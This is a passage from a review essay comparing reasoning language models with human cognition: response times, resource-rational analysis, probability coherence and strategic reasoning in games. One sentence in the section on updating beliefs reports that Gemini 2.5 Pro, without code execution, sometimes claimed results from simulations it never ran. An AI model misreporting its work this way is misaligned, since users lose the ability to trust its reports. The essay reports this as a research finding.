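| Averages by slurs, topics and users | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
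| Averages by slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Averages by slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

Averaging over random groups of the same sizes left the correlation at 0.14 to 0.19, so averaging alone doesn't explain the rise. The same kinds of pair are hard for the models and for people. But at a correlation of 0.19, token count accounts for less than 4% of the variation in single response times, so it poorly predicts how long one person will take over one pair.

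### Low, medium and high effort

Hu and Wang tested whether the match with people depends on a model's effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on all of the 2025 study's tasks except ARC. The average correlation within tasks was between 0.51 and 0.52 at every setting, and the correlation between task averages stayed near 0.89.

But the setting barely changed the models' behaviour. In arithmetic, the average token count was almost the same at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang write in their methods that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting did not change reasoning length, and it largely did not. They still conclude that training fixes how a model divides its reasoning between problems. That may be right, but their experiment gives it little support.

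Their arithmetic comparisons are more useful. They checked whether models wrote more for subtraction than for addition, with a carry than without, with three numbers than with two, and with two digits than with one. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. These results are evidence that the models don't simply pad every answer, but we would expect the same from any procedure that writes out the steps, since a carry is an extra step.

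How a model learns to reason seems to matter more than the setting. Hu and Wang cite earlier work on models that learned by imitating another model's reasoning texts. These models still wrote long texts, but their average correlation with human response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

### Where the link is weak or missing

*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with invented words that sound Italian. In one, people saw a real word and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 people.

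DeepSeek-R1's token counts did not reliably correlate with human response times in either experiment, under either of two prompts. For o4-mini, one of four correlations (0.28) was significant. If the eight tests across both models were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about a third of the time. o4-mini wrote more on items that divided people more evenly, but only in the second experiment. The study could also have missed a modest link, because with 50 items an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of nearly 0.3.

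People judge invented words partly by how their letter sequences resemble those of real words, and language models split words into tokens that may hide these cues. In the first experiment, the reasoning models agreed with individual people no more often than chance. If the items that are hard for people aren't hard for a model, there is no reason to expect its token counts to follow human response times. But in the second experiment, the models agreed with people somewhat more often and their token counts still didn't follow response times, so this can't be the whole explanation.

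*MentisOculi* (2026) found another mismatch on visual puzzles. People spent more time as the puzzles became harder, but Gemini 3's token use did not rise between the third and fifth difficulty levels. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on records of a search algorithm solving mazes. The number of steps the algorithm takes is an exact measure of a maze's difficulty. On unfamiliar mazes, the length of the networks' output tracked the number of steps only loosely, and mainly when the mazes resembled those in training. These networks are far simpler than commercial reasoning models, but the results show that output length need not track difficulty on unfamiliar problems.

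### A shared ranking is enough

A person adding long numbers on paper and a program that prints every step of the same sum will both take longer when the numbers have more digits. Their times will correlate, although the program isn't weighing evidence and has nothing like caution.

Suppose that difficulty explains a share h of the variation in human times and a share m of the variation in token counts, and that the rest is unrelated noise. The correlation between the two measures is then

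r = √(h·m)

Difficulty alone could produce the average correlation of 0.57 between human times and token counts in the 2025 study. It would do so if it explained 80% of the variation in average human times and 40% of the variation in token counts.

Arthur's data on errors support this explanation. People got 82.5% right on the items DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% on those it answered wrongly, so many of the same items were hard for both. This similarity might help a moderation team pick out the kinds of case that need a human reviewer. But it is a similarity between rankings of items, while a response-time model has to make predictions about repeated attempts at the same item, including how the times are distributed, whether errors are slower than correct answers, and what happens when the chooser becomes more cautious.

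### The shape of the distribution

Human response times usually have a long tail of slow answers. The ex-Gaussian distribution, the sum of a normal and an exponential variable, often fits them well. *Conditional GLMMs for reaction times in choice tasks* (2025) distinguishes descriptive curves like this one from models that derive the distribution from a mechanism. A good ex-Gaussian fit to a language model's reasoning token counts would therefore not identify the mechanism that produced them.

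Of these experiments, only the moderation study compared the shapes of the distributions of human response times and model token counts. Human times had a single peak, but the token counts of five of the six models were distributed differently. Several models seemed to have one peak for short reasoning and another for long reasoning. But the data combine easy and hard pairs, so a single process whose length depends strongly on difficulty could also produce two peaks.

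A proper test needs many runs of one model on one item. Arthur collected 10 to 25 runs per item for three models and calculated their averages and spreads, but didn't fit a distribution. The spread differed a lot between models. A typical run differed from the item's average by a factor of about 1.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 for gpt-oss-20b.

### Slow errors

The slowness of errors is the best examined of the three. Wang (2026) reanalysed the 2025 study's data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. Hard items take longer and produce more errors, so Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same item. The table shows how much longer or shorter the successful attempts were.

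| Task | People | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning, fitted separately | 52% longer | 36% longer |
| Relational reasoning, fitted together | 60% longer | 39% shorter |

On ARC puzzles, token counts still partly followed the human ranking of items, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five models. But the relation between time and success was the opposite of the human one. Models that failed tended to keep writing, while people who failed often stopped early. The quickest quarter of human failures had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79.

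The relational result is much less certain. Each model made only five to eight errors, and the direction of the result for the models depends on whether Wang estimates item difficulty from the models alone or from models and people together.

The data also contain only one run per model and item, so the models' figures compare different models on the same item, while a response-time model describes repeated attempts by one chooser. Slow errors are not enough to reject accumulation, because versions of the drift diffusion model in which the strength of the evidence varies from trial to trial predict them. ARC puzzles, which people can abandon halfway, also differ greatly from the quick two-way choices the model was built for.

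Models not trained for reasoning can also write more when they answer incorrectly, as DeepSeek-V3 did on relational problems. On tasks about what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models' errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the hardest benchmark. That comparison did not include human response times.

### Caution

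Hu and Wang's effort settings hardly changed the amount of reasoning, so their experiment couldn't test for a speed-accuracy trade-off. Arthur's smaller experiment with gpt-oss-20b came closer to testing for one. High effort raised accuracy on the hardest third of the items from 54% to 69%, with no reliable gain on the easiest third. The correlation with human response times was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort. The gain in accuracy resembles the effect of caution in people, but Arthur didn't fit a model that could separate caution from better use of the evidence.

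Researchers could also test whether higher stakes lengthen a language model's reasoning by giving it the instructions used with people in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026). People spent longer typing their answers when those instructions made a question seem important, though typing time is only a rough measure of deliberation.

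Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random and running each model many times on every item. This would show how accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning and supply the distributions and repeated errors that current data lack. However, a fixed budget is a deadline, so it interrupts only long attempts. A less cautious chooser would stop sooner on easy items too, so an instruction to answer quickly might better match reduced caution, provided that it shortens the reasoning.

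## Does resource-rational analysis explain errors and effort?

Token counts show how much a reasoning model computed, but not whether the computation was worth doing. Psychologists study that question in people with resource-rational analysis. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that the mind tends to use the strategy h that maximises

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of computing h]

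Resource-rational analysis considers only strategies that the brain can carry out. It counts against each strategy mainly the time and attention it takes away from later decisions. Someone who wants to win at least $5 might look at two gambles out of seven and take the second because all its payoffs are above $5. They may miss a better gamble, but they save the effort of examining the other five. On this view, many human errors result from strategies that make good use of limited time and attention overall.

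Deciding how much to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give that decision. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that this leads to an infinite regress. Lieder and Griffiths avoid it by assuming that people rarely solve the problem themselves, because evolution, development and learning have already supplied suitable strategies. A language model would have to get such strategies from training.

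### Is one more step of thought worth it?

The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve a decision, minus the value of the time and effort it takes. Suppose one of two options pays £10 and the other pays nothing. Each time a person imagines the outcome, the result has a 60% chance of favouring the £10 option. The person imagines it a fixed number of times and chooses the option favoured most often.

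| Imagined outcomes | Chance of being right | Expected payoff | Net payoff at 50p each | Net payoff at 20p each | Net payoff at 5p each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | £5.00 | £5.00 | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| 1 | 60% | £6.00 | £5.50 | £5.80 | £5.95 |
| 3 | 65% | £6.48 | £4.98 | £5.88 | £6.33 |
| 5 | 68% | £6.83 | £4.33 | £5.83 | £6.58 |
| 7 | 71% | £7.10 | £3.60 | £5.70 | £6.75 |

The person should imagine one outcome if each costs 50p, three if each costs 20p, and at least seven if each costs 5p. So at 20p, the best fixed plan leaves the person wrong 35% of the time.

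Looking only one step ahead can give the wrong answer. A second imagined outcome can only agree with the first or produce a tie, so it adds nothing by itself. It is worth having at 20p only because it makes a third one useful. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model of human planning that includes this effect by counting the later computations that each computation makes possible.

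### Choice as a tilted default

Ortega and colleagues express the trade-off without listing any strategies. The chooser has default probabilities q, which describe what it would do without deliberating, and pays a price for moving away from them. It selects the choice probabilities P that maximise

Σ P(k)·V(k) − (1/β)·Σ P(k)·log[P(k)/q(k)]

Here V(k) is the value of option k, and the sum after the minus sign measures how far P has moved from the default. The solution, which also appears in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), is

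P(k) = q(k)·exp(β·V(k)) / Σⱼ q(j)·exp(β·V(j))

At β = 0 the chooser follows its default, and as β grows very large it always takes the best option. If the default makes all options equally likely, the formula is the ordinary softmax rule. In economic terms, the inverse of choice consistency (1/β) is then the amount of value that a unit of information must add to be worth processing.

In the earlier choice between a gamble worth 6 and a sure 5, a chooser with β = 1 and equal defaults takes the gamble 73% of the time. If its default is instead to take the sure option 80% of the time, it takes the gamble only 40% of the time. With β = 3 and the same default, it takes the gamble 83% of the time. When the two options are worth the same, it takes the sure one 80% of the time whatever β is, which resembles how most of Marks and Vollberg's language models handled ties. But this default is mathematically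 the same as a constant preference for the sure option, so a good fit would not show that the language model was saving computation.

Ortega and colleagues describe deliberation as drawing candidates from the default until one is good enough. The cost grows with the logarithm of the expected number of draws, so it isn't a count of tokens either. Going from 8 expected draws to 64 doubles the cost, but a reasoning model that wrote out each candidate at equal length would need eight times as many tokens.

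### What are a language model's resources?

A language model that answers directly can't adjust how much it computes, but researchers could still use resource-rational analysis to ask whether training has led it to make good use of the fixed amount of computation available for each token. The context window, which limits how much text the model can take into account at once, is another resource. Reasoning tokens are the closest parallel to human thinking time. Training also uses computation, but this happens before the model answers anything.

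It is less clear what a model loses by generating another reasoning token. Users spend more money and wait longer, but a model that reasons for longer about one question doesn't have less time for the next. Unless it is close to a length limit, only its training or instructions could give it a reason to be brief.

Developers can supply a cost explicitly. Oh and Gobet describe a training method that De Sabbata and colleagues published in 2024, with the reward

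log P(correct answer with the reasoning) − log P(correct answer without it) − c·(number of tokens)

If the penalty c is 0.001 per token, raising the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 90% justifies up to 588 tokens of reasoning, while raising it from 90% to 99% justifies up to 95. Models trained with such a penalty learned to write less on easy problems and more on hard ones. Language models can therefore learn to adjust their effort to the problem, but this doesn't show that ordinary training teaches them to.

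### Choosing the cost afterwards

Critics often object that resource-rational analysis can make any behaviour look optimal. In the example, stopping after three imagined outcomes is best if the cost is between 17p and 24p, stopping after one is best between 24p and £1, and not thinking at all is best above £1. A researcher who picks the cost after seeing the behaviour has not explained it. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one can construct an objective that makes any given policy optimal.

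The best reply is to measure the costs independently. Lieder and Griffiths recommend five steps:

1. State the problem that the mind has to solve.
2. Specify the available algorithms and their costs.
3. Find the algorithm with the best trade-off.
4. Test its predictions.
5. Revise the assumptions if the predictions fail.

The objection could apply again at the last step, but any revised assumptions about costs must be more realistic in light of the evidence. The analysis may also end with its predictions still wrong. In the example, a researcher would first measure how long it takes to imagine an outcome and what that time is worth, and only then predict when the person stops.

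Researchers can count a language model's tokens exactly, but they usually don't know how much training penalized using them, if at all. They could instead state a penalty per token in the prompt, vary it, and test whether the amount of reasoning changes as resource-rational analysis predicts.

### Do models change strategy when a problem grows?

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether language models economise without any explicit reward for it. Each problem listed the values of 3 to 16 on-off variables over several trials, and each trial's outcome. Two of the variables determined the outcome through a stated logical rule, such as "both are on", and the model had to identify the pair. The researchers created 3,000 problems using ten rules.

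A solver can check one pair at a time against all the trials, which Hu and colleagues call permutation. Or it can take one trial at a time and cross out every pair that the trial rules out, which they call elimination. In the worst case the two require similar amounts of work, but elimination takes more memory because the solver has to keep track of all the remaining pairs.

The models tested were DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, and the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-Next-80B. All four mostly used permutation when there were very few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. The shift was weaker when the rule was "exactly one is on" (XOR) or its opposite, and the Qwen models hardly used elimination for these rules. Another language model classified the strategies, and its labels matched human labels in 86 of 100 test cases.

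Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from letting models compute more when they answer. They argue that elimination isn't worthwhile for XOR because each trial rules out few pairs, but a simple calculation suggests that a typical XOR trial rules out more pairs than a trial with the rule "both are on". With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs. If half the variables are on in a trial, "both are on" leaves 28 pairs when the outcome is positive and 92 when it is negative, an average of 77. XOR leaves 64 when the outcome is positive and 56 when it is negative, an average of 60.

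The difficulty may be keeping track of which possibilities remain. After a positive outcome under "both are on", the solver can cross out every variable that was off. Under XOR, the solver can rule out only certain combinations, not any single variable. The models' avoidance of elimination could still be sensible, but for a reason the study didn't measure.

The study also assumed how much effort each of the two strategies takes. It didn't compare how many tokens each needs on the same problem, or calculate when a solver should switch. The best statistical model of strategy choice, based on the number of pairs and trials, had a pseudo-R² of only 0.16. DeepSeek R1's answers grew steadily longer with the number of variables and trials, but so would the output of any program that checks them all, as in the letter-counting task. Hu and colleagues mention that long reasoning might reflect limits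 on how well attention maintains information. The experiment shows that strategies change with the structure of a problem, which is necessary for resource rationality but far from sufficient.

### Effort that buys nothing

Other evidence suggests that language models allocate effort poorly. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared agents at different effort settings on tasks that they solved at every setting. The agents used far more tokens at higher settings. The setting acted more like a fixed multiplier on computation than an upper limit.

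An agent can't know in advance that its first solution will be correct, so some extra checking may be reasonable rather than wasteful. But a resource-rational agent should check less when a task is obviously easy, and these agents didn't reduce their effort on easy tasks.

Models may also fail to detect when a question needs more reasoning. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 language models took a graduate economics exam. Adding a red herring to the questions lowered their accuracy, but on average they used no more reasoning tokens and responded about 12% faster. If they didn't detect the added difficulty, the effort of reasoning longer may have little to do with these errors.

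### The Bayesian sampler

Resource-rational analysis has also produced models of how people judge probabilities. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, start from someone at a village fair who wants to know how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stand. They can remember or imagine a few throws and count the hits. With only one imagined throw, the raw frequency must be 0% or 100%, which is too extreme, so the sampler corrects for the small sample by adding the same imaginary count ψ to hits and misses. (The paper calls this pseudo-count β, but it has nothing to do with choice consistency.)

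With N samples and a true underlying probability p, the average judgement is

[N/(N + 2ψ)]·p + ψ/(N + 2ψ)

With five samples, one pseudo-count each way and p = 0.9, this gives (5/7)·0.9 + 1/7, or about 0.79. With p = 0.1, it gives about 0.21. The sampler therefore pulls judgements towards 50%, as people often do, and the pull weakens as the number of samples grows.

The correction makes judgements more accurate if most events don't have extreme probabilities. For an event with p = 0.7, five raw samples give an average squared error of 0.042, and the correction reduces it to 0.025. At p = 0.9, the correction raises the error slightly, from 0.018 to 0.022.

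But the corrected judgements no longer obey the laws of probability. For any events A and B,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The sampler adds ψ/(N + 2ψ) to each judgement. This identity adds two judgements and subtracts one, so its average is 1/7, or 0.14, instead of zero. Identities with equal numbers of positive and negative terms still average zero, and those with two more positive terms than negative ones are twice as far from zero. Human judgements roughly follow this pattern.

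We can't tell from average judgements how many samples a person used. Five samples with a pseudo-count of 1 give the same averages as 50 samples with a pseudo-count of 10. A rival theory, in which people sometimes misremember whether an event happened, gives the same averages for many kinds of judgement. Repeated judgements help identify the number of samples because fewer samples produce more variation. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 16 percentage points with five samples and 5 percentage points with 50 samples.

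### Human-like incoherence in older models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied these identities to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and asked the models separately for the probability of each event and of its combinations with the other. All four models' judgements deviated from zero in much the same pattern as people's, with smaller deviations in the larger models. When the researchers repeated each question five times, judgements near 50% varied more than those near 0% or 100%, as people's do.

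Neither result is strong evidence that the models sample as people do. Zhu and Griffiths note that always answering 50% would produce a similar pattern in the identities. Repeated judgements that average close to 0% or 100% also can't vary much, because a probability has to stay between those limits.

Their explanation starts from next-token prediction, which under certain assumptions is mathematically equivalent to inferring a hidden cause of the text and then predicting from it. They suggest that when the text is a question about a probability, the model infers the underlying probability by combining the evidence with a prior, as the Bayesian sampler does. The derivation assumes that the order of the text doesn't matter, that the model's answer matches the probability it infers, and that the most likely value is close to the average. They present the connection as a conjecture, and their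 data don't distinguish the sampler from the misremembering theory.

### Coherence in 2026

Recent models do much better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability. In one item, sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. A model can estimate the probability of closure directly, or combine separate estimates for the cases where one source, a newspaper, is careful or careless. With the correct numbers, the two routes agree:

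0.258·0.114 + 0.742·0.374 = 0.307

Here 0.258 is the probability that the newspaper is careful, and 0.114 is the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful. Potash asked for every estimate in a separate conversation and measured the gap between the two routes in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. For some items, Potash asked each question in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent gaps.

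| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average direction | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

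The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives more weight to large errors and comes from fewer items. Its confidence interval excludes zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. A positive direction means direct answers were higher than combined ones.

The language models don't all err in the same direction, but this alone doesn't rule out the Bayesian sampler. With five samples and one pseudo-count each way, the sampler's average judgements for the textile plant would be 36% directly and 35% by combination, a gap of only 0.06 in log-odds, because the pseudo-counts pull both towards 50%. Accuracy is a better test. The sampler's direct answer would miss the true 31% by 0.25 in log-odds, whereas the models' direct answers missed by only 0.09 on average when the prompt stated all the numbers. Five samples are too few to explain that accuracy.

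When the prompt used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, the models made much larger errors, partly because they had to guess what the words meant. The largest gaps appeared when the models also had to judge whether several linked claims were all true. Gemini's direct answers to such questions tended to be too low compared with its other estimates, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's tended to be too high, as the sampler predicts if people use fewer samples for combined events.

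The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and within each model, the wording that led to longer reasoning didn't lead to smaller gaps. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning tokens work like samples, which implies that longer reasoning should make judgements more coherent. Potash didn't vary the amount of reasoning experimentally, so forcing a model to reason much less could still make its judgements less coherent.

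A user can also use the gap to identify suspicious answers without knowing the correct ones. In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two estimates that disagree can't both be right.

### Updating beliefs

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that coherence depends on whether a model can see its earlier answers. They looked for sets of judgements that would guarantee a loss if the model bet on them. For example, a model that gives two mutually exclusive events probabilities of 60% and 50% would pay £1.10 for a pair of bets that return at most £1. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B produced such sets in more than half of the scenarios for almost every rule of probability tested.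 When all the questions were in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

A model's earlier answers can affect its later ones. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that one of two people was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. In almost every run, the models estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes it certain that the surgeon is the doctor. When Claude gave that estimate first, it always put the probability that the doctor was the surgeon at 100%. When it gave the estimate last, its median answer was 95%. People showed a smaller order effect. Claude apparently applied its own estimate consistently only once it was written in the conversation, so for this model the text served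 as a kind of memory.

Filbry and colleagues also tested how models revise probabilities as evidence arrives. In one task, the models had to identify a fictional protein from a series of measurements, and the prompt supplied all the necessary probabilities. Without reasoning, their estimates soon moved far from the correct answer. With reasoning, recent models such as Gemma 4 31B came very close to it after every measurement. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it couldn't run code it sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, it nearly matched the ideal answer.

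These results are compatible with Potash's. Some reasoning makes a large difference compared with answering at once, but more text may add little once a model has done the calculation. Filbry and colleagues found that their reasoning models typically used thousands of unnecessary tokens to recheck a correct answer. A limit on computation can therefore explain many errors in direct answers, but resource-rational analysis is much worse at explaining how much these models reason.

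### Errors from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) explain a language model's errors in terms of the problem it was trained to solve. Like resource-rational analysis, their approach assumes that a system has adapted to a goal. They take that goal to be predicting the next word of internet text, even when a user asks for something else. They predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task is and how probable the input and the correct output are as text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

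"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. It translated into Pig Latin correctly 42% of the time for the most common version and 23% for a rare one. These figures are for models from 2023 and are out of date, but the contrasts still help to separate the two explanations.

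A limit on computation doesn't predict such differences. Moving each letter back 12 places in the alphabet takes the same steps as moving it back 13, but the 13-place cipher is over 100 times as common on the internet. To explain the differences by saying that familiar tasks take the model less effort, researchers would need to measure effort independently instead of choosing values afterwards to fit the results.

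The tilted-default formula can combine the two ideas, though McCoy and colleagues don't use it. Here q is the probability of an answer as ordinary text, and V is its value for the task. If a familiar sentence is 1,000 times as probable by default as the correct one, the correct one is more likely to be chosen only if β times its advantage in value exceeds the natural log of 1,000, about 6.9. Training for the task or more computation could raise β, but unusual answers would still be harder to produce than common ones.

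McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction and left later training for future work. A full account of a reasoning model would have to include the rewards used in post-training. If developers reward correct answers and don't penalise token use, training encourages a model to keep checking an answer that is already right. The excessive checking that Filbry and colleagues observed would then be well adapted to those rewards, even though it wastes the user's time and money.

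## Do models of limited strategic reasoning predict play in games?

Unlike in most of the tasks so far, the best choice in a game depends on what the other players do, so a player has to predict their moves. Game theory's standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own move. People often depart from it in unfamiliar games, and behavioural economists have built models of limited strategic reasoning to predict how.

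### Two thirds of the average

In one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In a level-k model, a level-0 player ignores the others and guesses at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects only level-0 players and guesses 33. A level-2 player expects only level-1 players and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. As the level rises, the guess approaches zero, the Nash equilibrium.

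The cognitive hierarchy model is less rigid. A player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, with level j appearing in proportion to

τ^j / j!

where τ is the average level in the population. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects three level-1 players for every two at level 0. Their average guess is 40, so the level-2 player guesses 27 instead of 22.

Both models predict that people's guesses will spread over several levels, mostly low ones. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) puts the usual human τ between 1 and 2, which implies an average guess between about 38 and 30. In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, the average first guess was 36.7.

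### Quantal response

Simple level-k players always make the best reply to what they expect the other players to do. Under quantal response, better replies are more likely but not certain. Quantal response uses the softmax rule, where β is choice consistency and the value of each move is its expected payoff against the other players.

Level-k models attribute departures from Nash equilibrium to mistaken beliefs. In a quantal response equilibrium, players predict each other's noisy choices correctly, so the departures come from imperfect replies. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* found that a model with both features fitted people's choices better than models with only one.

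*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six language models on a game that shows how the predictions differ. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns 8 for Top and Left, 2 for Bottom and Right, and 1 otherwise. Column earns 1 for Top and Left or for Bottom and Right, and 2 otherwise. In equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time, however large the prize for Top and Left is, because any other mix would let Column earn more by favoring Left or Right.

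A level-1 Row expects Column to choose at random. Top is then worth 4.5 and Bottom 1.5, so Row always chooses Top. A quantal response equilibrium also predicts more Top than Bottom, but at most about 85% Top if both players have the same β. People chose Top 96% of the time. With reasoning on, the six models, which included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, chose it 95% to 99.7% of the time. Level 1 therefore predicts Row's choices better than either equilibrium does, for both people and models.

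### Games that tell ten levels apart

Researchers can infer a player's level of reasoning from a move only if each level makes a different move. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) shows that some games used to test language models don't meet this condition. Suppose two players claim shares of ten items and get nothing if the claims add up to more than ten. If level 0 claims seven, then level 1 claims three and level 2 claims seven, the same as level 0.

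They built four games in which each level of reasoning up to 9 or 10 leads to a different choice. In the first, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that number, plus 24 if it is exactly two below the opponent's or 8 if it is exactly one below. Level 0 chooses 70, level 1 chooses 68, and level 10 chooses 50. In the auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12. In the demand game, two players claim shares of 20, and if the claims are too high, the lower claimant still gets 80% of their claim. The fourth game seats five players in a ring. Its sequence of choices starts 20, 17, 14, 11 and then jumps to 18, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 gets the fifth number wrong.

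The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In the recursive condition, the prompt gave the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and the correct reply was one level higher. In the inductive condition, the prompt gave no level, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models made the move the study counts as correct. The last column is for the least noisy histories.

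| Game | Moves at levels 0 to 3 | Recursive, Sonnet 4.6 | Recursive, other three | Inductive, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 70, 68, 66, 64 | 49.0% | 88.5–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 54.0% | 87.5–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Demand game | 20, 19, 18, 17 | 49.0% | 83.5–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring | 20, 17, 14, 11 | 41.1% | 71.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |

When the prompt gave the level, Qwen and DeepSeek usually reasoned to the required depth, up to level 10, while Gemma tended to fail at levels 9 and 10. Sonnet 4.6 played one level too low whenever the correct level was 5 or higher. Its individual steps were almost always right, but it stopped one step early. A player with a ceiling at level 4 would instead have made the level-4 move against every deeper opponent. Sonnet's errors began exactly where the prompt switched from describing opponents in words to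 naming them by number, and Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from that of depth.

They conclude that inferring an opponent's level from past moves is much harder for the models than using a stated level. But the scoring may explain much of the drop in accuracy. The past moves contain quantal noise, and the best reply to a noisy opponent can differ from the best reply to one who makes no errors. In the auction, the study's formulas imply that a level-4 opponent bids 4 with only 63% probability and 5 with 23% probability. The best reply is then to bid 6, which earns 4.9 on average, while the bid of 5 that the study counts as correct earns 4.0. If answers one level off are also accepted, accuracy in the auction rises to between 77.5% and 89.5%.

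The gap between the best reply and the answer key is larger in the demand game. Against a level-3 opponent, who most often demands 17, the best demand is 13, but the key gives 16, which is three levels away. Accepting answers one level off hardly helps. The models may therefore have judged many opponents correctly and chosen better replies than the key's. In the first game, they chose 70 in 64 of 80 runs against the deepest-reasoning opponent, where the key gives 50. Choosing 70 always earns 70, while choosing 50 earns about 68 on average against that opponent's noisy play.

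### What fitted levels measure

In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated reasoning levels from choices instead of stating the opponent's level. Six language models played 15 two-player games, four classic and eleven randomly generated, for 30 rounds each, for a total of 14,400 choices. The models had to answer with a single number and no explanation. They then fitted a level-k model with random errors and a cognitive hierarchy model to the choices, both with levels 0 to 3. The table shows the average fitted levels.

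| Language model | Level-k | Level-k, after chat | Level-k, with memory | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

The language models' ranking depends on which cognitive model is used. Llama has the highest reasoning level in the level-k model but the third highest in the cognitive hierarchy model. The levels also depend on the prompt. Adding a record of earlier rounds raised every language model's level, while discussing the game with an adviser, played by the same language model, lowered it for all but DeepSeek.

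A lower fitted level doesn't necessarily mean shallower reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so players at every level above 0 defect. The equations can explain cooperation only as random play or error. Liu, Du and colleagues suggest that chat made the models more cooperative, which would lower their fitted levels even if the models had analysed the game perfectly.

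They also report that each model's level varied little between opponents, and take this as evidence that the method is robust. But a model without memory had no information about the opponent in its prompt, so it had nothing to adapt to.

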